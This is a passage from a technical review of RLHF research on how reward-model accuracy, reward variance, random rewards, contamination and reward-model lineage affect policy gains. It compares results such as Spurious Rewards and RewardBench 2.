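| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.131 | −0.036 | +0.009 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | −0.024 | +0.019 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.091 | −0.008 | −0.022 | −1.3 |

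The optimizer, training prompts and KL coefficient were the same throughout, so the effect of this swap depends on the starting policy. For the second and third policies in the table, the 90% intervals for the difference in gain are roughly 0.02 to 0.06 and −0.04 to −0.02. Because one interval is entirely above zero and the other entirely below, the swap passes VanderWeele and Knol's test for a change of sign, though choosing this pair after seeing the results makes the test too lenient.

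For the three smallest policies, the difference in reward variance has the same sign as the difference in gain and is of similar size, but for two of the three larger policies it has the opposite sign. Differences in on-policy accuracy match the differences in gain about as well.

High variance also didn't help a reward model that was often wrong. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most but never produced the highest gold reward.

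### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance ignores which answers a reward model gets wrong. Shang and colleagues study this by following each answer's logit during training. For a tabular policy, it changes at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$, the same expression as the slope above. An answer's logit therefore rises only if the answer scores above the policy's current average, and it rises slowly if the answer is rare. They sort errors into three groups:

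- Harmful errors include scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can lead the policy to the bad answer. Giving a bad but common answer a middling score can also do harm, because the policy may stall on it.
- Benign errors barely affect training. An answer with a score below the policy's average generally loses probability, so it hardly matters how far below the score is, unless the answer is actually the best one. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign.
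- Beneficial errors give a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise settle on.

A rare error that is harmless in a short training run can dominate a long one. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues about rare answers holds for a fixed training time, and the probability that counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially as that time grows. This is consistent with the earlier example in which one overrated answer in 10,000 ruined a policy, because that example used the exact solution to the training objective, which policy gradient approaches only after long training.

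Their example of a beneficial error has one answer with a gold reward of 1, a mediocre answer with 0.8 and three bad answers with −1. The policy starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones 15% each, so its average gold reward is $0.05 + 0.4 - 0.45 = 0$. If training uses the gold reward, the best answer's logit initially rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster that the best answer's probability falls. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the gradient is nearly zero.

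Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average score is −0.9, the best answer's logit rises at $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and every other logit falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Without the error, the policy takes longer to get there, and the extra time grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

Reward variance gives the wrong prediction here. It starts at 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the error, yet training with the error reaches the best answer first. Training with the correct rewards is slower because the variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer. With the error, gold reward falls slightly at first as the mediocre answer loses probability, so a developer who had to stop early would do better with the correct rewards.

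This analysis covers a single prompt, exact gradients and answers with unrelated features. Shang and colleagues also show that if the best and mediocre answers have similar features, learning one helps the policy learn the other, so it need not stall. If their features are opposed, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best answer.

They found similar behavior in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier for the starting policy, giving half a point for each rule could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both rules avoided this problem in about half the runs. In the other half, the policy learned neither rule, because it rarely produced an answer that earned any reward.

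### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy penalizes benign errors as heavily as harmful ones. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which also takes account of the policy. For each prompt, it compares one chosen answer $y^+$ with one or more rejected answers $y^-_k$, and counts the ranking as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the starting policy. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 3. If the policy's average is 2.5, this still counts as an error. If the average is 4, it doesn't, because training would push the policy away from both answers.

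The team tested the measure by training four starting policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to give the answers did not consistently help. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* prompts predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

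The measure can differ from ordinary accuracy only when the policy's own answers score well. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, one reward model's accuracy was 93.0% by this measure and 85.0% by the ordinary one. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no instruction training, the two were almost the same, probably because most of the answers in the dataset scored above the policy's average. All 13 reward models had ordinary accuracies between 77.8% and 86.4%, a narrow range that makes any correlation harder to detect.

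One reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, had strikingly different effects on the four policies:

| Starting policy | Change in gold reward | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 19.1% |

A GPT model, not ArmoRM, judged the win rates, using answers from a single run, so the collapses are not a quirk of ArmoRM. For OLMo, this reward model gave the largest gain of all 13. Its accuracy on the dataset's answers was 82.8% in every row, because those answers do not depend on the policy. Its harm-aware accuracy was 85.0% for the policy that collapsed completely and 85.4% for OLMo, so that measure did little to predict the collapse.

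### Does reward variance explain the effect of the starting policy?

Reward variance could explain why the starting policy moderates the effect of a swap between reward models, though it is not itself a moderator. The same swap might speed up training for one policy by raising the variance and slow it down for another by lowering it, as happens in the three-answer example.

The best evidence that variance itself matters comes from the shrunken version of ArmoRM, which ranks answers exactly as ArmoRM does but made training slower. Razin and colleagues tried this only with Pythia policies, so they did not test whether variance accounts for differences between policies.

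The team's GRPO runs suggest that variance isn't the whole explanation. The team reports using two answers per prompt in its policy gradient runs. With two answers, GRPO rescales any unequal rewards to +1 and −1, which removes the size of the gap between them. RM-Tulu-V2-8B still beat GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.101 against 0.067, and still lost to it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 0.139 against 0.159. So which answers each reward model preferred must have mattered, as well as how far apart it scored them.

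The results with rescaled rewards also suggest that variance may be partly a sign of something else, such as how much a reward model has learned about the policy's typical answers. For the last row of the correlation table, the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance. This gave every reward model the same average variance at the start of training, and hence the same theoretical bound. The original variance figures still correlated at 0.936 with the rise in the score used for training.

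Low reward variance also cannot explain a collapse like the one with internlm2-1.8b-reward. It can slow training, but a fall of 1.945 in gold reward requires the policy to have moved far in the wrong direction. The collapse fits a reward model error that only some starting policies can reach.

A better candidate is the covariance between the reward model's scores and gold reward, measured on the policy's own answers to the same prompt. Covariance is the correlation between the two rewards multiplied by both standard deviations, so it is large only when the reward model separates likely answers in the right direction. For policy P in the three-answer example, the accurate model's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with gold reward and a covariance of 0.03. The flawed model's scores have a correlation of 0.96 and a covariance of 0.22.

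In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by editing a reward model in eight ways to change how much it favored features such as headings and lists. They trained six policies with each edited version and six with an unedited control, for a total of 54 runs. Before training, they forecast each edit's effect from the edit's covariance with gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast and actual rankings of the edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.89.

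But the forecast did not stay accurate. A similar forecast of the gap between the reward model's score and gold reward was also accurate at first, but by step 200 the ranking of the edits had reversed. Training changes the policy's answers, so measurements on the starting policy go out of date. The example with the mediocre answer has the same problem, since the correct rewards start with a covariance of 0.82 and the helpful error with only 0.10. The six policies also shared a base model and differed mainly in their random seeds, so the experiment does not show that covariance explains differences between model families.

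Variance is therefore best treated as one part of the explanation, mainly for short runs with optimizers that use the size of the reward. To isolate its effect, an experimenter could take several starting policies, widen or narrow the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing their order, and train each policy for short and long runs. If variance explains the reversals between policies, giving two reward models equal variance on each policy should remove them.

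## Random rewards that improve some models and not others

If a coin toss decides the reward for each answer, the reward carries no information about quality, so any improvement must come from the starting policy, the prompts or the training algorithm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model this way and raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards had little effect on models from other families or made them worse.

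### Five rewards for one model

The mathematics model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and started at 49.4%. The team trained it for 300 steps using GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and changed what earned a reward of 1:

| Rewarded answers | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
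| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers with a result in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-label reward never ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, yet it beat the random reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels were close to the truth, so matching them took mostly sound reasoning. But this run used only prompts where the model's most common answer was wrong, so it differed from the other runs in its prompts as well as its reward.

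The team then repeated the experiment with eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random and wrong-label rewards.

### Clipping and existing habits

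GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward set by coin toss is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it, and its expected effect is zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes the expected effect nonzero. GRPO makes several updates with each batch of answers. Clipping cancels further rewards for a token (a word or part of one) once it has become more than 20% more likely since the batch was sampled, and cancels further penalties once it has become more than 20% less likely. Both rules push the token back toward its earlier probability.

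The upper limit is 2.4% for a token with a probability of 2% and 102% for one with a probability of 85%. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the common token is never subject to the downward push but still gets the upward one. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although the model cannot run code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, about half the actual gain.

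To test whether the habit itself matters, the team made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |

OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its answers, and those answers were less accurate than the ones without code. The format and wrong-label rewards harmed this model on their own. When the team also required answers to contain no Python, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-label reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same requirement removed the benefit of the format reward. The gain from the wrong-label reward remained on MATH-500, so writing code cannot be the only behavior that helps.

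### Weak baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the starting models than those published by the developers or measured in standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when measured properly.

An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* supports this objection. With meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8%, nearly as high as the 70.8% it reached under the default prompt after training with random rewards. Training with correct rewards brought its score to 78.5%. Better formatting explains little of the placeholder's effect, since the share of answers with a readable result rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

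A weak baseline inflates the gain from each reward, but not the difference between two rewards, because both runs start from the same policy with the same prompt. This model scored 7.7 points higher when trained with correct rewards than with random ones, whatever its true starting score. The debate about accuracy concerns this effect of changing the reward.

### Contaminated test questions

The model may also have seen the test questions during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the questions word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

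The team then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

Results on AIME, a mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, but the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model. However, each year has only 30 questions. Besides being new, the generated arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 because it consists of long calculations with answers like 6490.42220471333, where the model's usual habits may not help.

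Other uninformative or weakly informative rewards do improve models on fresh questions. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports considerable gains on three uncontaminated test sets from rewarding only an answer's format and length. Those features may be related to correctness, so this is weaker evidence than gains from a random reward would be. Contamination probably explains part of the MATH-500 result, but it cannot explain every case.

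### Failures to reproduce

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward runs and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that it contributed at most about a seventeenth as much to the training signal as the rest did.

That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because with random rewards the rest of the signal averages zero, while clipping pushes in a consistent direction. Summed over about 300 answers, a consistent push one seventeenth the size of independent noise would match the noise, though the actual push may be far smaller. The unclipped runs are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary for improvement. Shao and colleagues had also seen some unclipped runs reach high scores, but found no improvement on average.

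Chen, Li and colleagues think a model's strength matters more. Random rewards improved a stronger Llama model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar improvement. The difficulty of the prompts also mattered, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the team trained it on harder problems.

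Their theory explains only part of this. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal from random rewards as

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct. In each case, the loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The formula therefore shows that a strong policy with 14 correct answers loses less than one with 8, but it does not show why the strong policy should improve.

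According to Chen, Li and colleagues, a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and could harm it. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still open, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, but adds that they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

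### Identical answers and rewards, different policies

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the effect of the starting policy more cleanly. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the team assigned the answers random rewards. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set.

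| Answers from | Policy trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the whole difference. Memorized test questions cannot explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. But in ordinary training with fresh answers, the average change for each of twelve versions from this later stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10 points.

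In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In one run, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They acknowledge that the models may simply be becoming more reliable at producing answers they could already give.

The advantage of correct rewards over random ones also depended on the starting policy. For a policy taken from early in pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 points and random rewards raised it by 0.5. For one taken from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, a difference of 75 points. For one taken soon afterward, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points, from 13.5% to 40.3%, so correct rewards could do better by at most 60 points.

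### Predicting gains from the starting success rate

A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so researchers try to predict gains from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Suppose two policies both have a pass@1 of 10%. The first always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of solving each problem. The first has a pass@32 of 10% and the second 97%, and only the second can learn from correct rewards.

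Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. Versions with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. Starting pass@k therefore predicts the final score but not necessarily the gain, because the final score partly reflects the starting score. On harder problems, a 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher than the smaller model but gained no more. Pretraining the smaller model on an additional 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical data substantially increased its gain.

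After supervised fine-tuning, a higher pass@1 can predict a worse result from reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 before reinforcement learning and the best pass@10 after it, within one family of models. Too much fine-tuning can raise a policy's pass@1 but leave it with little variety in its answers to learn from. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends choosing fine-tuned models by pass@k at large $k$ instead.

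*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold, in a synthetic world, in the expected number of answer groups that contain a success with a new action. The model learned the new action and applied it widely when this number was above the threshold; otherwise, training strengthened its existing behavior. The fitted relationship did not carry over to lower learning rates or new model sizes, so the threshold must be re-estimated for each setup.

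Predicting which individual problems will improve is harder. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best measure from the starting model had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.17 with the gains for two base models. The gains of another model trained from the same base were a better predictor, at 0.52 and 0.34, partly because both sets of gains were calculated from the same starting samples. With separate samples, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28 for the other model's gains, and to 0.28 and 0.16 for the starting model's measure.

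These studies mostly predict what happens with correct rewards. Predicting the effect of accuracy requires predicting how much better a policy does with correct rewards than with poor ones. Two versions of OLMo, one from the end of pretraining and one from soon afterward, could both learn from correct rewards but gained very different amounts from random ones.

### From checked answers to learned reward models

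The OLMo comparisons are good evidence that how much reward accuracy matters depends on the starting policy. They do not show that the effect can reverse, since correct rewards never did clearly worse than random ones. They also do not identify which property of the policy matters, because the saved versions differ in everything the model learned between them. The Python experiments come closer to identifying one, because they changed a single habit directly, which helped one model and hurt others.

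A learned reward model could have a similar effect. If it prefers a format or length that happens to accompany correct answers from one policy, it may raise that policy's benchmark score and lower another's, even though it ranks answers poorly. This is a concern for any study that judges reward models by mathematics and coding scores, as Malik and colleagues did. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding runs with uninformative rewards as controls. In a reward model study, such a run would show how much of the gain is possible without any information about answer quality.

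Inaccurate reward models, however, are not harmless in the way random rewards appear to be, because their mistakes are consistent enough for a policy to exploit. The runs in *Spurious Rewards* also had no KL penalty, which would have limited how much training could strengthen the models' existing behaviors. And RLHF often starts from a policy that is already extensively trained. When Shao and colleagues tried Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning, even correct rewards improved them only minimally.

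## Matched and mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2

Two reward models in *RewardBench 2* rank in opposite orders under best-of-16 and PPO. Malik and colleagues built one from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was also their starting policy, and it scores 49.8 on the benchmark. They built the other, which scores 72.9, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a separately fine-tuned model with the same pretrained base. Their other PPO runs help show how much of the reversal is associated with lineage, because some of the reward models differ in almost nothing else.

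### The two tests

The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results covers seven test suites, and the benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor.

That correlation depends partly on the starting policy. The team also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little. Tulu 3 8B SFT gave a clearer signal because its answers varied more in quality.

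The 17 PPO runs used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference dataset and a KL coefficient of 0.05. All 17 reward models had to use the same tokenizer as the policy, since mixing tokenizers is hard to implement. This excluded families such as Qwen, so even the mismatched reward models are closely related to the policy. Each result is an average over nine test suites, taken from the best checkpoint across several training settings.

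### Seventeen runs in three groups

Nine reward models match the policy. They come from Tulu models, and their training data include the prompts used in PPO. Three more also come from Tulu models, but the team deliberately made them poor by training them on flipped preferences. The other five are mismatched. Three come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two come from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset. The table gives each group's average, with the range in parentheses. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO.

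| Group | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 50–69 | 51.9 (48.0–53.8) | 60.1 (59.5–60.7) |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6–42 | 36.8 (20.8–49.8) | 49.5 (38.0–56.4) |
| Mismatched | 5 | 66–73 | 53.2 (49.2–56.4) | 56.4 (54.5–58.5) |

Among the matched reward models, PPO results hardly change as the benchmark score rises from 49.8 to about 68.5. The least accurate of the nine trails the best by 5.8 points in best-of-16 but by only half a point in PPO. The PPO results are close to the 60.3 that a Tulu model reached through DPO on the same preference data, so the data or the test suites may be limiting the policy more than the reward model is.

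Accuracy matters much more among the low-scoring reward models. Guessing would score about 25 on most of the benchmark, so the reward model that scores 6.1 usually rates worse answers higher, and training with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0. A reward model that scores 21.9 left the policy almost where it started, at 54.2, and one that scores 42.0 brought it to 56.4.

Correlations between benchmark scores and results, calculated from the published figures, depend heavily on which groups one includes:

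| Runs included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Matched and mismatched (14) | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Matched only (9) | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| Mismatched only (5) | 0.97 | −0.95 |

A straight line through all 17 PPO runs rises by 2.1 points for every ten points on the benchmark. Without the three poor reward models, it falls by 2.2 points, and in the matched group alone it falls by only 0.2. The slope for all 17 runs depends mostly on how many poor reward models the team chose to include, and the slope without them depends mostly on how many mismatched ones it included. There are few runs, and the −0.95 comes from only five.

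The same problem affects other benchmarks. All five mismatched reward models score higher on the original RewardBench than any of the nine matched ones, yet all five trained worse policies with PPO than any matched model did.

### Separating lineage from training data

The mismatched group combines two kinds of mismatch, which the team also varied separately. The comparisons below use reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, and average runs with identical listed settings.

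| Change to the reward model | Effect on best-of-16 | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama instead of Tulu lineage, trained on both datasets | +2.3 | −5.3 |
| Llama instead of Tulu lineage, trained on Tulu data | +1.4 | −3.5 |
| Skywork instead of Tulu data, with Tulu lineage | −4.1 | −1.4 |

Runs with identical listed settings, which probably differ only in their random seeds, ended 0.8 points apart in one case and 1.3 in another. The PPO losses from changing lineage are much larger than these gaps, while the loss from changing the data is not.

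Changing lineage has opposite effects under the two optimizers, so it can explain the reversal. Changing the data lowers both results, which suggests that reward models trained only on Skywork data are simply worse at judging answers to these test questions, and that their benchmark scores don't reflect this. Among the best reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, training on Skywork instead of Tulu data raised accuracy from 71% to 94% on questions about staying on topic, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on factuality.

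These results also don't establish that the prompts are responsible, because the Skywork and Tulu datasets differ in size (80,000 and 270,000 comparisons), answers and labels as well as prompts. To find out whether the prompt distribution moderates the effect, the team would have needed to train policies on Skywork prompts too and check whether the Skywork reward models then did better.

The lineage result has a similar gap. Llama-based reward models trained a Tulu policy poorly, but every run started from that same policy, so we don't know whether a Llama-based reward model would do better with a Llama policy, as it should if matching is what counts. Testing this would take at least four runs, with each of two reward models training each of two policies. There is also no PPO run for a Llama-based reward model trained only on Skywork data, so we can't tell whether the effects of the two mismatches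 accumulate.

Malik and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to match lineages by applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. That is sensible for developers with a similar setup, even if the reason for the loss is unknown.

### Why lineage might matter in PPO

One possible reason is the value network, which PPO uses to estimate its baseline. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, initialized this network from the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) also found that initializing it from a general reward model worked best. Malik and colleagues based their PPO settings on the study by Ivison and colleagues, so they probably initialized the value network from the reward model too. If so, changing the reward model's lineage also changed the value network, and some of the loss could come from worse baselines.

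Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common on each of two prompts, and that good answers earn 1 and bad answers earn 0. The right baseline is 0.5 for both prompts. If the value network instead predicts 2 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, PPO pushes down the probability of every answer to the first and pushes up the probability of every answer to the second. The updates still favor good answers on average, but they are much noisier. Starting every value network from the same Tulu model, whatever the reward model, would show how much this matters, as would repeating the comparison with RLOO or GRPO, which have no value network.

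Another possible reason is that reward models favor text from related models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found a slight preference for answers from a reward model's own base model or its family. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the Tulu policy, so a preference for Llama's style has little effect on which one is chosen. PPO can move the policy toward that style, whether or not the answers improve. This would explain the change of sign without involving the value network, and comparing the trained policies' writing with Llama's would test it directly.

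Selecting the best checkpoint is a less likely explanation for the loss. The team gave the mismatched reward models extra chances by training with them again at a KL coefficient of 0.0325, and the gap remained. This looser coefficient would not help if the problem were overoptimization, but early checkpoints partly make up for that because the policy has not yet moved far. The published scores don't include the KL divergence each run reached, so it is unclear whether the mismatched reward models moved the policy further.

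Selecting each run's best checkpoint could, however, have made the plateau look flatter than it is. A reward model that trains well at first and later ruins the policy is scored only on the policy's best checkpoint. Taking the maximum also reduces random variation. If each run has ten equally good checkpoints with independent noise, the best scores vary only about 0.6 times as much as the scores of single checkpoints. A developer who must choose a stopping point in advance might see larger differences between the nine matched reward models.

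### An earlier plateau

Ivison and colleagues had already found a plateau with an older policy, Tulu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 on their tests before PPO. They built four reward models from Tulu 2, in two sizes. They trained two only on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the PPO prompts, and two on a mixture of six datasets about four times as large as UltraFeedback.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO |
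|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The four reward models' RewardBench scores differ by almost 19 points, but their PPO results differ by only 1.2, the same range as in Malik and colleagues' matched group. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the worst policy. At both sizes, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone gave a slightly better policy than the one trained on the mixture, although the mixture includes UltraFeedback. The largest gain from a bigger reward model was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

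An average score can also stay flat while some of its component scores rise and others fall. When the team continued training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, but scores on GSM8K and an instruction-following test fell. The start of a plateau and the best checkpoint therefore depend on the mix of tests.

### Changing the policy's prompts

Unlike the later study, this one also changed the policy's training prompts while keeping the reward models the same. If the effect of a better reward model differed between prompt sets, that would be evidence of an interaction between the reward model and the prompts.

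General performance barely changed. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average slightly with all four reward models. Replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B one raised the average by 0.6 points with the original prompts and by 0.5 with the new ones.

The result was different when Ivison and colleagues aimed only to improve performance on GSM8K and trained on 20,000 prompts from a single source. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. They suggest that it generalized poorly to prompts it had not seen. The benefit of a larger reward model thus depended on whether the smaller one could accurately score answers to the new prompts.

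The 70B reward models ran with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 and the 13B ones with 0.05, which complicates the comparison. The team chose these values because the larger reward models benefited from a looser penalty and the smaller ones did not. The comparison is fair for a developer who tunes the penalty for each reward model, but it does not show the reward model's effect at a fixed coefficient.

The effect of adding prompts also seems to depend on the starting policy. With the 70B UltraFeedback setup, adding mathematics and coding prompts barely changed the Tulu 2 policy's reasoning score, from 53.9 to 53.1, but the score of a policy built from Llama 3 dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. This is one pair of runs and may be unstable, but the 20-point drop is far larger than any effect of the choice of reward model in this study.

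### Human votes on nine policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people instead of test suites to judge the trained policies. Their starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The team ranked the answers with each of nine reward models, then paired the top answer, as chosen, with one from a randomly selected rank, as rejected. They trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, and users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, cast 12,190 blind votes.

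The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The starting policy scored 1178, slightly above four of the nine trained ones. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. InternLM2-20B-Reward was better than the 7B version at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (63% to 60%), but the 7B version produced a clearly better policy (1204 to 1173).

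Accuracy could still predict the votes when the researchers measured it on the right data. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and its results reached a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the final scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. But with nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many metrics and categories to find it.

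Sharing a lineage with the policy did not determine how the reward models ranked here. Training with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the policy, led to a score of 1176, well below the score with InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family. This fits both explanations for the lineage effect in PPO, because DPO has no value network and all the answers came from the starting policy, so the reward models could not reward a drift toward another model's style. But the reward models also differ in their training data, which could hide a benefit from matching. Frick and colleagues also warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

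### Reward models from other families

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran a small PPO test in which the policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and none of the six reward models shared its lineage, since all came from the Llama and InternLM families. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's benchmark of personal preferences had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance, so these results neither support nor contradict the idea that PPO poses a special problem.

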